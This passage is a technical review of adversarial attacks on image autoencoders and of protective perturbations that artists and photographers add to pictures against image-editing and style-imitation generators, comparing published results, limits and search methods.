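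The simple autoencoder scored 27 on MNIST under the latent attack. If its curve was straight, the hinge was at a distortion of about 0.54. The smaller limit would allow at most a sixth of that, and the reconstruction would still look like the original. The larger limit could reach the hinge only if the best perturbation changed every pixel equally, and a change of 64 file steps would be easy to see. For SVHN the score was 19, which on the same assumption puts the hinge at 0.38. If two photographs typically differ by 0.2 per value, the limit of 10 steps allows a distortion of 0.2, about half of what is needed.

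So the complaint is plausible for these models, at least for the smaller limit. The estimate relies on L2 curves from later models with different latent sizes and assumes the penalized attacks found near-optimal perturbations.

### When one attack fails and another succeeds

The results for DRAW show how risky that last assumption is. Judged by the latent attack alone, DRAW with attention and 16 steps looks almost impossible to attack, with a score of 95. The output attack halves that score to 47 by finding perturbations that the latent attack missed within the same range of distortions.

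When C is zero, distortion carries no penalty, so the attacker can replace the original with the target and match the latent distribution exactly. The search should have found this solution in every case, but a score of 95 suggests that it rarely did. The score also means that the attack did much worse than cross-fading would do on an autoencoder that reproduces mixtures faithfully.

The latent attack is probably harder in DRAW than in a simple autoencoder. DRAW has a latent distribution at every step, and the encoder's input at each step depends on what the decoder drew in earlier steps. To match the target's latent representation, a single set of pixel changes has to produce the right distribution at all 16 steps, whereas the output attack only has to get the final image right.

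An attacker can pick whichever method works better, so the lower of a model's two scores is the fairer estimate of its resistance. It is still an upper bound, since a third attack might work better than both. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that both the step-by-step painting and the attention mechanism matter for DRAW's resistance. Under the latent attack, going from 1 step to 16 raises the score from 19 to 75 without attention and from 33 to 95 with it. With the lower scores, the gains are only 7 and 14 points, and DRAW without attention is about as easy to attack as the simple autoencoder. DRAW with attention still scores higher, but mostly because of MNIST, where it scored 69 under the output attack, compared with 34 on house numbers and 40 on faces.

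The choice of attack changes which dataset looks hardest to attack. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues name CelebA as the hardest, and under latent attacks it scores slightly higher than MNIST, 49 to 47. But MNIST scores higher under output attacks, 46 to 31, and in their average over all attacks. Their statistical tests found significant differences throughout, but such tests show only that a given attack would give similar results on other image pairs and can't rule out a better attack.

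Later work on defences nevertheless relied heavily on the latent attack. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, called it the most effective attack known and used it with an L2 penalty and constants from the same range, 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰. They measured robustness partly by the attacker's loss at the end of the search, treating a higher loss as a sign of a more robust model. But a search that gets stuck also ends with a high loss, so a high loss could mean either that the model is robust or that the attack failed. Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, found searches that got stuck because the gradients nearly vanished as they passed back through the network. Using a loss designed to prevent this, they distorted the output of one large autoencoder, NVAE,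 38% to 57% more than earlier attacks did under the same per-pixel limits.

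## Whether the limit or the search method held autoencoder attacks back

Tabacof and colleagues blamed the per-pixel limit for the poor results of their first attacks on autoencoders, but a search that misses good perturbations within the limit would give equally poor results. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, attacked similar models at about the same time. FGSM, which has a per-pixel limit, failed almost completely, while a long search with an L2 penalty mostly succeeded.

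### Sending one picture and receiving another

Kos and colleagues imagine a sender and a receiver who save bandwidth by sharing a trained autoencoder. The sender transmits only the latent vector, and the receiver's decoder turns it back into a picture. The attacker has a copy of the autoencoder but can't tamper with the transmitted data, so they put a slightly altered kitten photo on a web page. The sender sees a kitten and passes it on, but the receiver gets a different picture, such as a request to send money to the attacker's account. The sender and receiver may also be separated by time, as when a surveillance system compresses video that another program analyses later.

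For the attack to succeed, the altered photograph must still look like a kitten, and the output must be clear enough to read. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (Lu and Chen, 2023) studies an attacker who can tamper with the latent vector in transit. Such an attacker doesn't have to alter the photograph.

Kos and colleagues attacked variational autoencoders (VAEs) and VAE-GANs. A VAE-GAN is trained together with a second network that tries to tell real images from generated ones. The VAE-GAN reconstructed digits noticeably better than the VAE did. The latent vectors had 50 entries for MNIST, 1,024 for SVHN and 2,048 for CelebA faces at 64 by 64 pixels. In most experiments the decoder received the mean of the latent distribution instead of a random draw from it.

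### Three attacks

In the first attack, the attacker trains a classifier on the latent vectors, leaving the autoencoder unchanged, and then alters the image until this classifier predicts the target digit. Because this turns the problem back into one of labels, any existing attack on classifiers can be used to alter the image.

The second attack uses the loss from the autoencoder's own training, which normally compares the reconstruction with the input. The attacker replaces the input in that comparison with the reconstruction of a target image. Every step of the search runs the decoder, so producing 1,000 altered digits took 734 seconds, compared with 236 seconds for the third attack.

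The third attack applies the method of Sabour and colleagues to the latent layer. It minimizes the L2 distance between the altered image's latent vector and the target's, without using the decoder.

All three mainly used a penalized search of 1,000 steps, in which a constant λ set how heavily distortion was penalized. To measure success, Kos and colleagues passed each reconstruction through the encoder and the classifier again, and counted the attack as successful if the classifier predicted the target digit. This gave them the clear threshold that Tabacof and colleagues lacked, although it depends on the classifier's output.

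| Attack | Mean L2 norm, MNIST | Equivalent even change (file steps) | Mean L2 norm, SVHN | Equivalent even change (file steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added classifier | 3.36 | 31 | 1.77 | 8 |
| VAE loss | 3.68 | 34 | 2.36 | 11 |
| Latent vector | 2.96 | 27 | 2.80 | 13 |

The conversions to file steps assume pixel values from 0 to 1.

Fooling the added classifier often failed to make the decoder produce the target digit. When the target was a 4, the classifier labelled the latent vector of every altered digit as a 4, yet none of the reconstructions counted as a 4, and most looked like a 5. Kos and colleagues explain that the classifier can be confidently wrong about latent vectors far from those of real digits, and that the decoder can't build a plausible picture from such vectors. A success rate based on the classifier's labels can therefore badly overstate how well an attack on an autoencoder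 works.

The latent attack did much better on MNIST. Every attempt produced the target digit when the target was a random image of a 0, 2 or 6, but none did when it was a random 8. When Kos and colleagues changed only the target, replacing the random 8 with the average latent vector of all 8s, between 12% and 100% of attempts succeeded, depending on the original digit.

On SVHN, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros, but some of the altered inputs had begun to look like zeros too. Kos and colleagues show twelve examples, of which eleven reconstruct as a zero. Two of the twelve altered inputs look like zeros, and another two can be read as either the original digit or a zero, so the attacker hadn't fully hidden the target from the sender in a third of the examples.

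### The comparison that Kos and colleagues didn't make

With untargeted FGSM on the VAE loss, none of the VAE's reconstructions changed class. Only two of the VAE-GAN's did, a 6 that became a 0 and a 9 that became a 4. It is tempting to read this as a defeat for the L-infinity norm, but the successful latent attack differed from FGSM in almost every respect:

| | FGSM on the VAE loss | Latent attack |
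|---|---|---|
| Gradients computed | 1 | 1,000 |
| Quantity the attack changes | VAE loss | Distance between latent vectors |
| Goal | Any other output | A chosen digit |
| Control on size | Fixed per-pixel limit | L2 penalty |
| Size on MNIST | ε not stated | Mean L2 norm of 2.96 |

The missing ε leaves it unclear whether FGSM failed because its perturbation was too small. An L2 norm of 2.96 equals an even change of 0.106 in each of a digit's 784 pixels. If Kos and colleagues used an ε much smaller than 0.106, FGSM had a much smaller perturbation to work with. If they used 0.25, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, FGSM could reach an L2 norm of 7.0, and the total size of the change can't explain its failure.

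FGSM may also have lacked a useful gradient. If the untargeted version maximizes the squared distance between the new reconstruction and the original one, its gradient is zero at the original image, because the distance there is zero, its minimum. A search can avoid this by starting elsewhere, but FGSM computes its only gradient at the original image. The ordinary VAE loss doesn't have this problem because it compares the reconstruction with the input. Kos and colleagues describe only the targeted version of the attack, so it isn't clear whether the problem arose.

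Testing the effect of the norm alone would mean keeping the latent loss, the target and the 1,000 steps the same, and running the search once with ‖r‖₂ ≤ 2.96 and once with ‖r‖∞ ≤ 0.106. Kos and colleagues didn't run this comparison. The two limits still wouldn't be quite equal, because pixels can't go outside their valid range. If that blocked half of the changes, the per-pixel attack would need an ε of 0.15, or about 38 intensity levels in an 8-bit image, to reach the same L2 norm.

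Their experiments include a cleaner test of the loss. On SVHN they attacked the VAE-GAN with the latent loss and with the VAE loss, using the same penalized method and a λ of 10 for both. The latent loss produced about 85 convincing zeros in 100, and the VAE loss about 5. The two losses have different scales, so the same λ doesn't penalize perturbations equally, and the VAE-loss perturbations were 16% smaller on average. That difference seems too small to explain the gap in success. An attack on an autoencoder can therefore fail because of its loss, even without a per-pixel limit.

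However, which loss works better depends on the images. On CelebA, Kos and colleagues got slightly better results from the VAE loss, with an L2 norm of 8.98, compared with 9.78 for the latent attack. They also found the VAE loss very successful on MNIST, although it resembles the output attack that only blurred the reconstructions in Tabacof and colleagues' experiments.

Kos and colleagues' report that the two losses work equally well on MNIST should be read with some caution. Two of their tables give the same success rates, to two decimals, for the latent attack and the VAE-loss attack on all 90 pairs of digits. They call this expected because the target images were the same, but two searches with different losses would hardly ever agree so exactly, and one table is probably a copy of the other. A separate table for the VAE loss gives different rates, though these are also high for most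 pairs.

### How much room the usual limits leave

The sizes in these experiments offer a second check on the claim that a per-pixel limit is too tight. The table compares them with the limit of 10 file steps that Sabour and colleagues used:

| Images | Values per image | L2 norm used by the latent attack | Largest L2 norm at 10 file steps | Smallest limit that permits the norm used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
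| MNIST | 784 | 2.96 | 1.10 | 27 steps |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 2.80 | 2.17 | 13 steps |
| CelebA | 12,288 | 9.78 | 4.35 | 22 steps |

Perturbations of the size used on all three datasets exceed a limit of 10 file steps, though only narrowly on SVHN. Some successful perturbations may still fit within the limit, because the penalized search doesn't look for the smallest one that works. But the sizes used are consistent with the estimate from the scores of Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues that this limit was probably too tight.

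### Attacks with an explicit ceiling

A penalty on perturbation size can also cause an attack to fail. Kos and colleagues tried an untargeted attack that pushed the latent vector as far as possible from the original's, but it usually produced nothing reasonable because, as they point out, that distance can always grow. If a perturbation of size s moves the latent vector by 5s and adds only s to the penalty, enlarging it always improves the objective, and the search continues until the pixels reach black or white. With a fixed limit, the search stops there instead. A targeted attack can work with a penalty because its loss can't fall below zero, but an untargeted attack on an autoencoder usually needs a fixed limit.

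*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) introduced such an attack, called "maximum damage". It searches for the perturbation within an L2 limit that changes the reconstruction most. In one experiment on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, the limit was 10. Spread evenly over a 28-by-28 picture, that allows a change of 91 per pixel on the 0–255 scale, so a limit alone doesn't keep an attack hard to see.

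In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett and colleagues also replaced the penalty in the targeted latent attack with an L2 limit, to make comparisons between models more consistent. Their maximum-damage attack, run with an L2 limit of 3, visibly changed an ordinary VAE's reconstructions. That limit is almost exactly the average perturbation size that Kos and colleagues needed on MNIST. A fixed limit therefore doesn't in itself prevent an attack from working, provided it is high enough. Both of these papers use L2 limits, though, so they don't show how much weaker an attack becomes when it has to spread the change evenly.

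### What a proof can rule out

A proof that no effective perturbation exists within the limit would show that the search method was not at fault. Such a proof first needs a definition of a successful attack, because autoencoders have no clear test for one. Camuto and colleagues call a model r-robust to a perturbation if the new reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within an L2 distance r of the original reconstruction. The margin is the L2 size below which every perturbation meets this condition.

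For a VAE whose encoder outputs independent normal distributions, they derive the approximate bound

margin ≥ σ · k / ‖J‖

Here σ is the smallest standard deviation among the latent variables, and J lists how steeply each latent mean changes with each pixel. ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of J's squared entries. The number k depends on how often the unaltered image's random reconstructions stay within r. For example, k is 2 if they do so 97.7% of the time, 1 at 84% and 0 at 50%.

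With σ = 0.1, k = 2 and ‖J‖ = 0.5, the margin is at least 0.4. For a digit, this covers every perturbation of up to 0.4/28 per pixel, or 3.6 file steps. Doubling the encoder's randomness would double the margin if k stayed the same. But if the noisier reconstructions stayed within r only 84% of the time, k would fall to 1 and cancel the gain. Camuto and colleagues likewise found that moderate encoder noise increased the margin in trained models, while too much ruined the reconstructions even without an attack.

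They also explain why a β-VAE resists attacks better. Its training applies a factor β to the penalty on distributions that differ from the common reference. A larger β raises the encoder's standard deviations and flattens its slopes, and both changes enlarge the margin. But the bound relies on a linear approximation of the encoder, and they could calculate the bound only after training.

Barrett and colleagues removed both restrictions by controlling the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 5 never moves its output more than five times as far as its input. Let a be the constant for the decoder, b the one for the encoder's mean, and s the L2 norm of the encoder's standard deviations, which they fix in advance. One of their two bounds guarantees r-robustness for every image up to

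margin ≥ √(½(r/a)² − 4s²) / b

With r = 8, s = 0.1 and both constants at 5, the margin is 0.22. For an image of a digit, this margin covers any change of up to 2 file steps per pixel. With both constants at 10, it covers only half a step. These guarantees are weak because r = 8 allows a large change to the reconstruction. Lower constants would strengthen them, but Barrett and colleagues found that reconstructions suffered too much when the constants were below about 5. With constants above about 10, the models were no more robust than ordinary VAEs.

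Within a VAE's guaranteed margin, no search method can succeed, so an attack fails because of the limit alone. Beyond that margin, the cause of a failure is unclear. Maximum-damage attacks on VAEs with a guaranteed margin suggested that the true margins were larger than the guaranteed ones, but Barrett and colleagues note that such estimates assume a search without defects. An ordinary VAE has no comparable guarantee, so any failed attack on one might be due to a poor search.

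### Gradients that fade before they reach the image

Ramanaik and colleagues, who developed the stronger attack on NVAE discussed earlier, trace many failed searches to particular layers. An earlier version of their paper, *GRILL* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025), is named after the attack. The name is short for gradient signal restoration in ill-conditioned layers.

Near a given input, each layer stretches changes in some directions and shrinks them in others. These scaling factors are the layer's singular values, and the layer is ill-conditioned if the largest is many times the smallest. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same factors as it carries the gradient from the output to the pixels. If three layers each shrink changes in one direction to a hundredth of their size, the gradient along that direction reaches the image at a millionth of its strength, and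 other directions dominate the total gradient.

In a linear network, a small gradient correctly indicates that a direction has little effect. It can mislead when a direction starts to matter only after a longer move. Suppose that a unit hardly reacts until its input has moved by 0.5, and then multiplies any further movement by 50. Close to the original image, the output's gradient gives an attacker almost no reason to change that input. If the limit lets the input move by 0.6, an attack that moves it that far anyway changes the unit's output by about 5. If the limit allows only 0.4, no attack can exploit this unit.

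GRILL gives the search a reason to push by including the hidden layers in its goal. Let D be the distance between the reconstructions of the altered and the original image, and dₖ the distance between their activations at layer k. The attack is

maximize D · (d₁ + d₂ + …) over r, subject to ‖r‖∞ = ε

Setting the norm equal to ε makes the attack use the full limit. Gradients of the early-layer distances don't pass through the later layers, so an ill-conditioned layer near the output can't block them. Suppose that the output has moved by 2 and the hidden layers by 3 in total, and that for one pixel the output distance has a slope of only 0.0001 while the hidden distances have a slope of 0.5. By the product rule, the slope of the output distance times the hidden distances is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.0001, or just over 1. If the output hadn't moved, the first term would be zero, which is one reason to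 start away from the original image.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested GRILL on four autoencoders of face images: β-VAE, TC-VAE, NVAE and DiffAE. β-VAE and TC-VAE have a training penalty meant to separate the latent variables. NVAE stacks latent variables in many layers, and DiffAE's decoder is a diffusion model, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak had earlier attacked β-VAE and NVAE in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021), aiming either for a chosen latent code or for any code very different from the original. GRILL is purely untargeted. In the main tests, each attack had to find one perturbation that worked on many images, and the table gives the average L2 change in the output over 2,000 of them.

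| Model | ε | Best earlier attack | GRILL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.05 | 7.41 | 7.86 | 1.06 |
| β-VAE | 0.07 | 9.08 | 12.76 | 1.41 |
| TC-VAE | 0.05 | 7.56 | 7.91 | 1.05 |
| TC-VAE | 0.07 | 9.61 | 11.61 | 1.21 |
| NVAE | 0.035 | 5.67 | 18.72 | 3.3 |
| NVAE | 0.04 | 6.00 | 50.79 | 8.5 |
| NVAE | 0.05 | 8.16 | 60.26 | 7.4 |
| DiffAE | 0.31 | 87.41 | 96.45 | 1.10 |
| DiffAE | 0.33 | 89.05 | 99.94 | 1.12 |

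The norm and the limit are the same within each row, so the difference comes from the search method. On NVAE, raising ε from 0.035 to 0.05 increased the effect of the best earlier attack by 44%, while switching to GRILL at 0.04 multiplied the effect by more than eight. The trade-off is far from linear here too, since GRILL's effect nearly tripled when ε rose from 0.035 to 0.04.

However, the size of the gain on NVAE is uncertain. The percentages reported with these results compare the best attack with the second best, which for NVAE is another form of GRILL, so they leave out most of the difference from earlier methods. The retitled version of the paper reports a gain of only 38% to 57%. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also excluded attacks on NVAE's output from the comparison because running its decoder is computationally demanding. On DRAW, an output attack had succeeded where the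 latent attack got stuck, so an earlier method stronger than those tested may exist for NVAE.

The pattern across models fits their explanation. NVAE has several layers with singular values close to zero, and the gradients of the ordinary latent attack on it clustered around zero. DiffAE's encoder is well-conditioned except in its last layer, and GRILL gained little on that model. A comparison of four models that differ in many other ways can't establish the cause, but the vanishing gradients on NVAE are direct evidence that the earlier searches were impaired.

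At the smaller limits on β-VAE and TC-VAE, GRILL gained only about 5%, and Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues acknowledge that its advantage shrinks as ε gets very small. The limit, more than the search method, probably held attacks back there. For DiffAE, the choice of distance measure mattered more than GRILL did. At an ε of 0.31, an ordinary latent attack moved the output by 48 when it maximized L2 distance and by 87 when it used the angle between latent vectors. An ε of 0.31 is about 40 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale if pixel values run from −1 to 1, and about 79 if they run from 0 to 1, so these attacks are far from invisible in either case.

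The search method therefore held back some attacks on large autoencoders, and a very small limit held back attacks on the simpler ones. Neither result fully addresses the goal of Tabacof and colleagues, who wanted the decoder to produce a particular image. At an ε of 0.04, GRILL often turned NVAE's reconstructions into something like noise, but an attacker who wants the receiver to read a request for money needs much more control over the output.

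## Protecting pictures from image generators: when the perturbation must be invisible to its own user

Some artists and photographers add adversarial perturbations to their own pictures before publishing them, to spoil the output if a stranger tries to alter the pictures with an image generator.

People who want to protect their pictures from image generators worry about editing and imitation. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of editing in which a generator turns a photo of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture on request. To imitate an artist, someone trains a generator further on the artist's work until it can produce new pictures in the same style. According to *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), this can take as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Shan, Cryan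 and colleagues surveyed about 1,200 people, nearly all of them artists, and 97% of the artists expected imitation to reduce some artists' job security. Of the artists who post their work online, 53% had already reduced or removed it or expected to do so.

An ordinary attacker only needs a change that nobody notices. An owner who alters a picture to protect it has to look at the result and publish it under their own name, but may accept a visible change if the protection is good enough. The acceptable size of the perturbation therefore depends partly on the owner's taste.

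Protective perturbations are older than today's image generators. *Copying As Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 paper by Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, who used perturbations to disrupt programs that manipulate faces. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) points out that such programs produced each fake in a single pass, so a picture's owner could easily compute a gradient for the whole process. A later method, Anti-Forgery, changed only a picture's colour channels, not its brightness, to keep the result looking natural.

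### What a diffusion model does with a photograph

Most of the generators in this field are latent diffusion models, which put a denoiser between the encoder and decoder of an autoencoder. The denoiser has learned to predict the noise in a latent. It removes that noise over many steps, each guided by the user's text, and the decoder then turns the denoised latent into a picture.

To edit a photograph, Stable Diffusion adds noise to the photograph's latent, then denoises it, guided by the text. Newer editors such as FLUX.2 instead start from pure noise and draw on the encoded photograph at every step (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026, *VETO*).

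### PhotoGuard

Salman and colleagues proposed two attacks, which they released under the name PhotoGuard. The first targets only the encoder E:

minimize ‖E(x + r) − z‖₂² over r, subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

Here z is the latent of some useless picture, such as a plain grey one. If the attack works, the denoiser receives something close to z, but it also still receives the text prompt. When Salman and colleagues asked for a wedding, the generator drew two men in wedding suits even from the protected photo, though with visible flaws.

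The second attack covers the whole generator f, including the text, and tries to make the finished edit match a useless picture y:

minimize ‖f(x + r) − y‖₂² over r, subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

In the same example, the wedding suits disappeared. This attack needs much more computation and memory because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. The full calculation needed more than the 40 gigabytes of memory on the researchers' largest graphics processor, so they computed the gradient through only a few steps.

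Both attacks used PGD with an ε of 16 file steps and 200 moves of 2 file steps each. (The printed pseudocode subtracts the whole perturbation again at every move, which would exceed the limit, so it must contain an error.) Salman and colleagues say they chose an ε large enough to disturb the generator but too small for people to notice. They report no viewer ratings to support the claim that people won't notice, and their limit is 60% higher than the one Sabour and colleagues mostly used.

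Salman and colleagues made 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared each edit of a protected picture with the same edit of the original, using the same random seed. On the SSIM scale, where identical pictures score 1, the edits averaged 0.58 with the encoder attack and 0.50 with the attack on the whole process. Random noise of the same size gave 0.75, which is well short of 1, although they call those edits almost identical to the unprotected ones. At least about half of the drop in similarity would therefore have happened with any noise of that strength.

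SSIM also measures only how different the edits are, not how realistic they look. A convincing wedding photo with different guests would lower the score too, but it wouldn't protect the two men. The evidence that the edits became unrealistic comes mostly from the examples Salman and colleagues show.

### A bad output is easier to get than a chosen one

PhotoGuard's encoder attack uses nearly the same formula as the latent attacks on small autoencoders, but its goal is easier to reach. Tabacof and colleagues had to match the target latent almost completely to get their chosen digit, whereas PhotoGuard succeeds if the edit is bad. The search moves the image's latent toward the grey target, but the protection can work long before the two match.

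A full match would probably be difficult. The encoder of FLUX.1 Kontext, one of the editors that Abdel Magid and colleagues attacked, turns a 512-by-512-pixel photo into 65,536 latent numbers. That is 12 input values per latent number, compared with 39 for the digits of Tabacof and colleagues.

Unlike a small autoencoder's decoder, a diffusion model can also use the text prompt and what its denoiser has learned about pictures to generate a plausible image from a damaged latent, which is how the wedding suits survived the encoder attack.

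### Protecting a face under a per-pixel limit

Imitation is a different problem because the imitator trains the generator on the protected pictures, so the owner has to choose the perturbation before that version of the generator exists.

*Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvDM, which uses the existing generator to perturb the picture. At each step, AdvDM draws fresh random noise and changes the picture in the direction that raises the denoiser's training loss. This produces a picture to which the model assigns a low probability. In *Mist*, Liang and Wu (2023) modified this loss and combined it with other terms, which they found gave better protection across different methods of imitation.

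Le and colleagues sought to protect people from DreamBooth, a method that teaches a generator a person's face from a few photos. Their best version uses a stand-in for the imitator's model. In each round, they train a copy of the stand-in on clean photos, perturb the photos they want to protect to raise the copy's loss, and then train the stand-in on the perturbed photos. From the second round on, the perturbation is adapted to a model that has already trained on earlier versions of it.

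The paper doesn't state the pixel scale of its default limit, 0.05. Judging by the reported average change, the scale probably runs from −1 to 1, which makes the limit about 6 file steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be 13. The table assumes the −1 to 1 scale. It shows results for 50 people with four protected photos each, and the last two columns describe the pictures that the imitator's generator produced.

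| Limit | File steps | LPIPS of the protected photo | No detectable face | Similarity to the real person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 7% | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.01 | 8% | 0.58 |
| 0.03 | 3.8 | 0.12 | 44% | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 0.21 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 12.8 | 0.40 | 76% | 0.21 |
| 0.15 | 19.1 | 0.50 | 80% | 0.15 |

A limit of about one file step leaves both the photo and the imitations almost unchanged. Most of the protection is gained between 1 and 6 steps. Tripling the default limit adds only 17 percentage points to the share of pictures without a face, while the LPIPS score more than doubles.

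Le and colleagues also asked 40 people to judge the imitations. Out of six pictures per person, participants rated an average of 4.72 as good quality without protection and 0.42 with it. The average number with the right identity fell from 3.70 to 1.16. These ratings show that the protection worked at the default limit, but they don't measure whether anyone would want to post the protected photos.

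### Glaze limits a perceptual distance instead

Shan and colleagues did ask that question about Glaze, their tool for protecting an artist's style. Glaze differs from the methods above in its target and its limit.

The Glaze paper argues that a generator's features are harder to shift than a face classifier's. A classifier needs only the information that identifies a person, while a generator needs objects, positions, colours and style to rebuild the picture. An attack that shifts all of these wastes much of the perturbation it is allowed. Glaze therefore makes a copy of the artwork in another style, such as Van Gogh's, then alters the original until its features resemble those of the copy. Since the two pictures differ mainly in style, most of the perturbation goes toward changing the style features.

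With Φ for the generator's feature extractor and x_T for the restyled copy, Glaze solves

minimize ‖Φ(x + r) − Φ(x_T)‖₂² + α · max(LPIPS − p, 0) over r

where LPIPS is the perceptual distance between the original and the altered artwork. The second term is zero until this distance exceeds p. With a p of 0.05, a picture at 0.04 pays nothing and a picture at 0.07 pays 0.02α. This is neither a strict limit nor an ordinary penalty, since small changes are free and larger ones are possible at a price.

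No formula converts p into file steps, because a low LPIPS score doesn't rule out a large change to a single pixel. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) gives this as one reason it didn't test Glaze at the same budget as the other tools. The researchers instead ran Glaze at its highest public setting, and Mist and Anti-DreamBooth at 8 file steps. They judged by eye that the pictures from Glaze looked no more altered than the others.

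To measure how visible the perturbations were, Shan and colleagues showed each of 1,156 artists three pairs of original and protected artworks and asked whether they would post the protected version. In a separate task, artists compared imitations with the original artist's work and rated how well the protection had worked.

| p | Protection rated successful | Artists willing to post |
|---|---|---|
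| 0 | 4.6% | – |
| 0.03 | – | 94.3% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | over 92% |
| 0.1 | 95.9% | – |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | about 33% |

Increasing the perturbation from 0.05 to 0.2 adds less than three percentage points of protection but reduces the share of artists willing to post the result by about 60 points, so the choice of 0.05 is well supported. However, artists may be willing to post a picture even when they can see the change. Shan and colleagues describe the perturbation at 0.2 as clearly visible, yet a third of the artists would have posted it. Many said they already add watermarks or reduce the resolution of what they post, which damages a picture more.

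The default setting of Anti-DreamBooth has an average LPIPS score of 0.21, about the level that two-thirds of these artists refused. The comparison is rough, because one study used artworks and the other used photos of faces, and the two may have computed LPIPS with different networks. It still suggests that a limit of about 6 file steps can be too high for many owners, and PhotoGuard allows 16.

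### Protection on current editors

Recent comparisons have had to deal with the fact that methods with the same ε can differ greatly in visibility. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) gave most methods 10 file steps but allowed 22 for one that uses LPIPS to scale its perturbation. Grebe and colleagues tested every method at 4, 8, 12, 16 and 32 file steps and then chose the limit with the lowest value of

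D = √(LPIPS² + (S/S₀)²)

where S is the share of edits that still succeed and S₀ is the share without protection. An LPIPS score of 0.1 thus counts as much as letting a tenth of the otherwise successful edits through. That exchange rate is a convention, and an owner who fears blackmail would probably choose a different one.

VETO and an earlier method, DeContext, both act on attention, the mechanism through which the editing model uses details of the photograph as it generates the new picture. DeContext reduces the attention from the new picture to the photograph. VETO spreads the attention out so that the model can't isolate the details it needs. The table shows results from a test on FLUX.2 with 30 pictures. Without protection, 80% of the edits succeeded.

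| ε (file steps) | VETO, 100 moves: success / LPIPS | DeContext, 100 moves: success / LPIPS | DeContext, 800 moves: success / LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7% / 0.04 | 60.0% / 0.03 | 46.7% / 0.03 |
| 8 | 3.3% / 0.15 | 43.3% / 0.11 | 23.3% / 0.12 |
| 12 | 0% / 0.26 | 46.7% / 0.16 | 13.3% / 0.21 |
| 16 | 3.3% / 0.36 | 43.3% / 0.19 | 13.3% / 0.29 |
| 32 | 3.3% / 0.69 | 40.0% / 0.21 | 6.7% / 0.51 |

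With VETO, a limit of 4 pixel levels is nearly enough, and raising it mostly makes the picture look worse. With DeContext, raising the limit beyond 8 hardly helps after 100 optimization steps because the search doesn't use the larger range well. With 800 steps it does, but the perturbation is also much more visible at the same ε. Each picture accounts for 3.3 percentage points in these results, so small differences are not meaningful.

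In a larger test, people judged whether edits within the original scene had succeeded. On FLUX.2, VETO at 4 file steps reduced the success rate from 89% to 0.7%, and PhotoGuard at 12 steps reduced it to 11%. FIBO-Edit, another recent editor, was much harder to disrupt. VETO needed 12 steps to reduce the rate there from 86% to 13%, and PhotoGuard left it at 59% even at 32 steps.

Abdel Magid and colleagues got a much worse result for PhotoGuard. At 12 file steps, 78% to 82% of edits still succeeded on FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO-Edit, about as many as without protection. Their own method does the opposite of DeContext by making the editor attend to the photograph so strongly that it copies the picture instead of editing it. At the same limit, this method reduced the share of successful edits to between 5% and 18% in three of four tests, and to 56% in the fourth.

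Both studies found that PhotoGuard does little on FIBO-Edit, so their results conflict only on the FLUX editors. FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 are different models, and the studies also used different pictures, search settings and judges. Abdel Magid and colleagues used a vision-language model as the judge. PhotoGuard's perturbations on FLUX were also more visible in the study by Grebe and colleagues, with LPIPS scores of about 0.22, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 in the other study. Whatever the cause, an ε that protects a picture from one editor may not work against another. Salman and colleagues warned in 2023 that they couldn't guarantee protection against future models.

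The tests so far used small pictures. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of about 11 megapixels, closer to what people share. Its method, SRIM, pushes the photo's latent as far as possible from its starting point, without any target. The table gives the average LPIPS distance between edits of the protected and unprotected photo made with FLUX.2-klein, a small version of FLUX.2. A higher distance means more protection. The PhotoGuard and Mist scores are for versions that Guo and colleagues adapted to large photos.

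| ε (file steps) | PhotoGuard | Mist | SRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.146 | 0.175 | 0.356 |
| 4 | 0.195 | 0.242 | 0.429 |
| 6 | 0.226 | 0.288 | 0.461 |
| 8 | 0.247 | 0.321 | 0.482 |

SRIM at 2 file steps changes the edits more than the older methods do at 8. For every method, the effect grows much more slowly than the limit ε. Quadrupling ε increases the effect by 35% for SRIM and 83% for Mist. As in PhotoGuard's original test, the scores measure how different the edits are, not how many failed.

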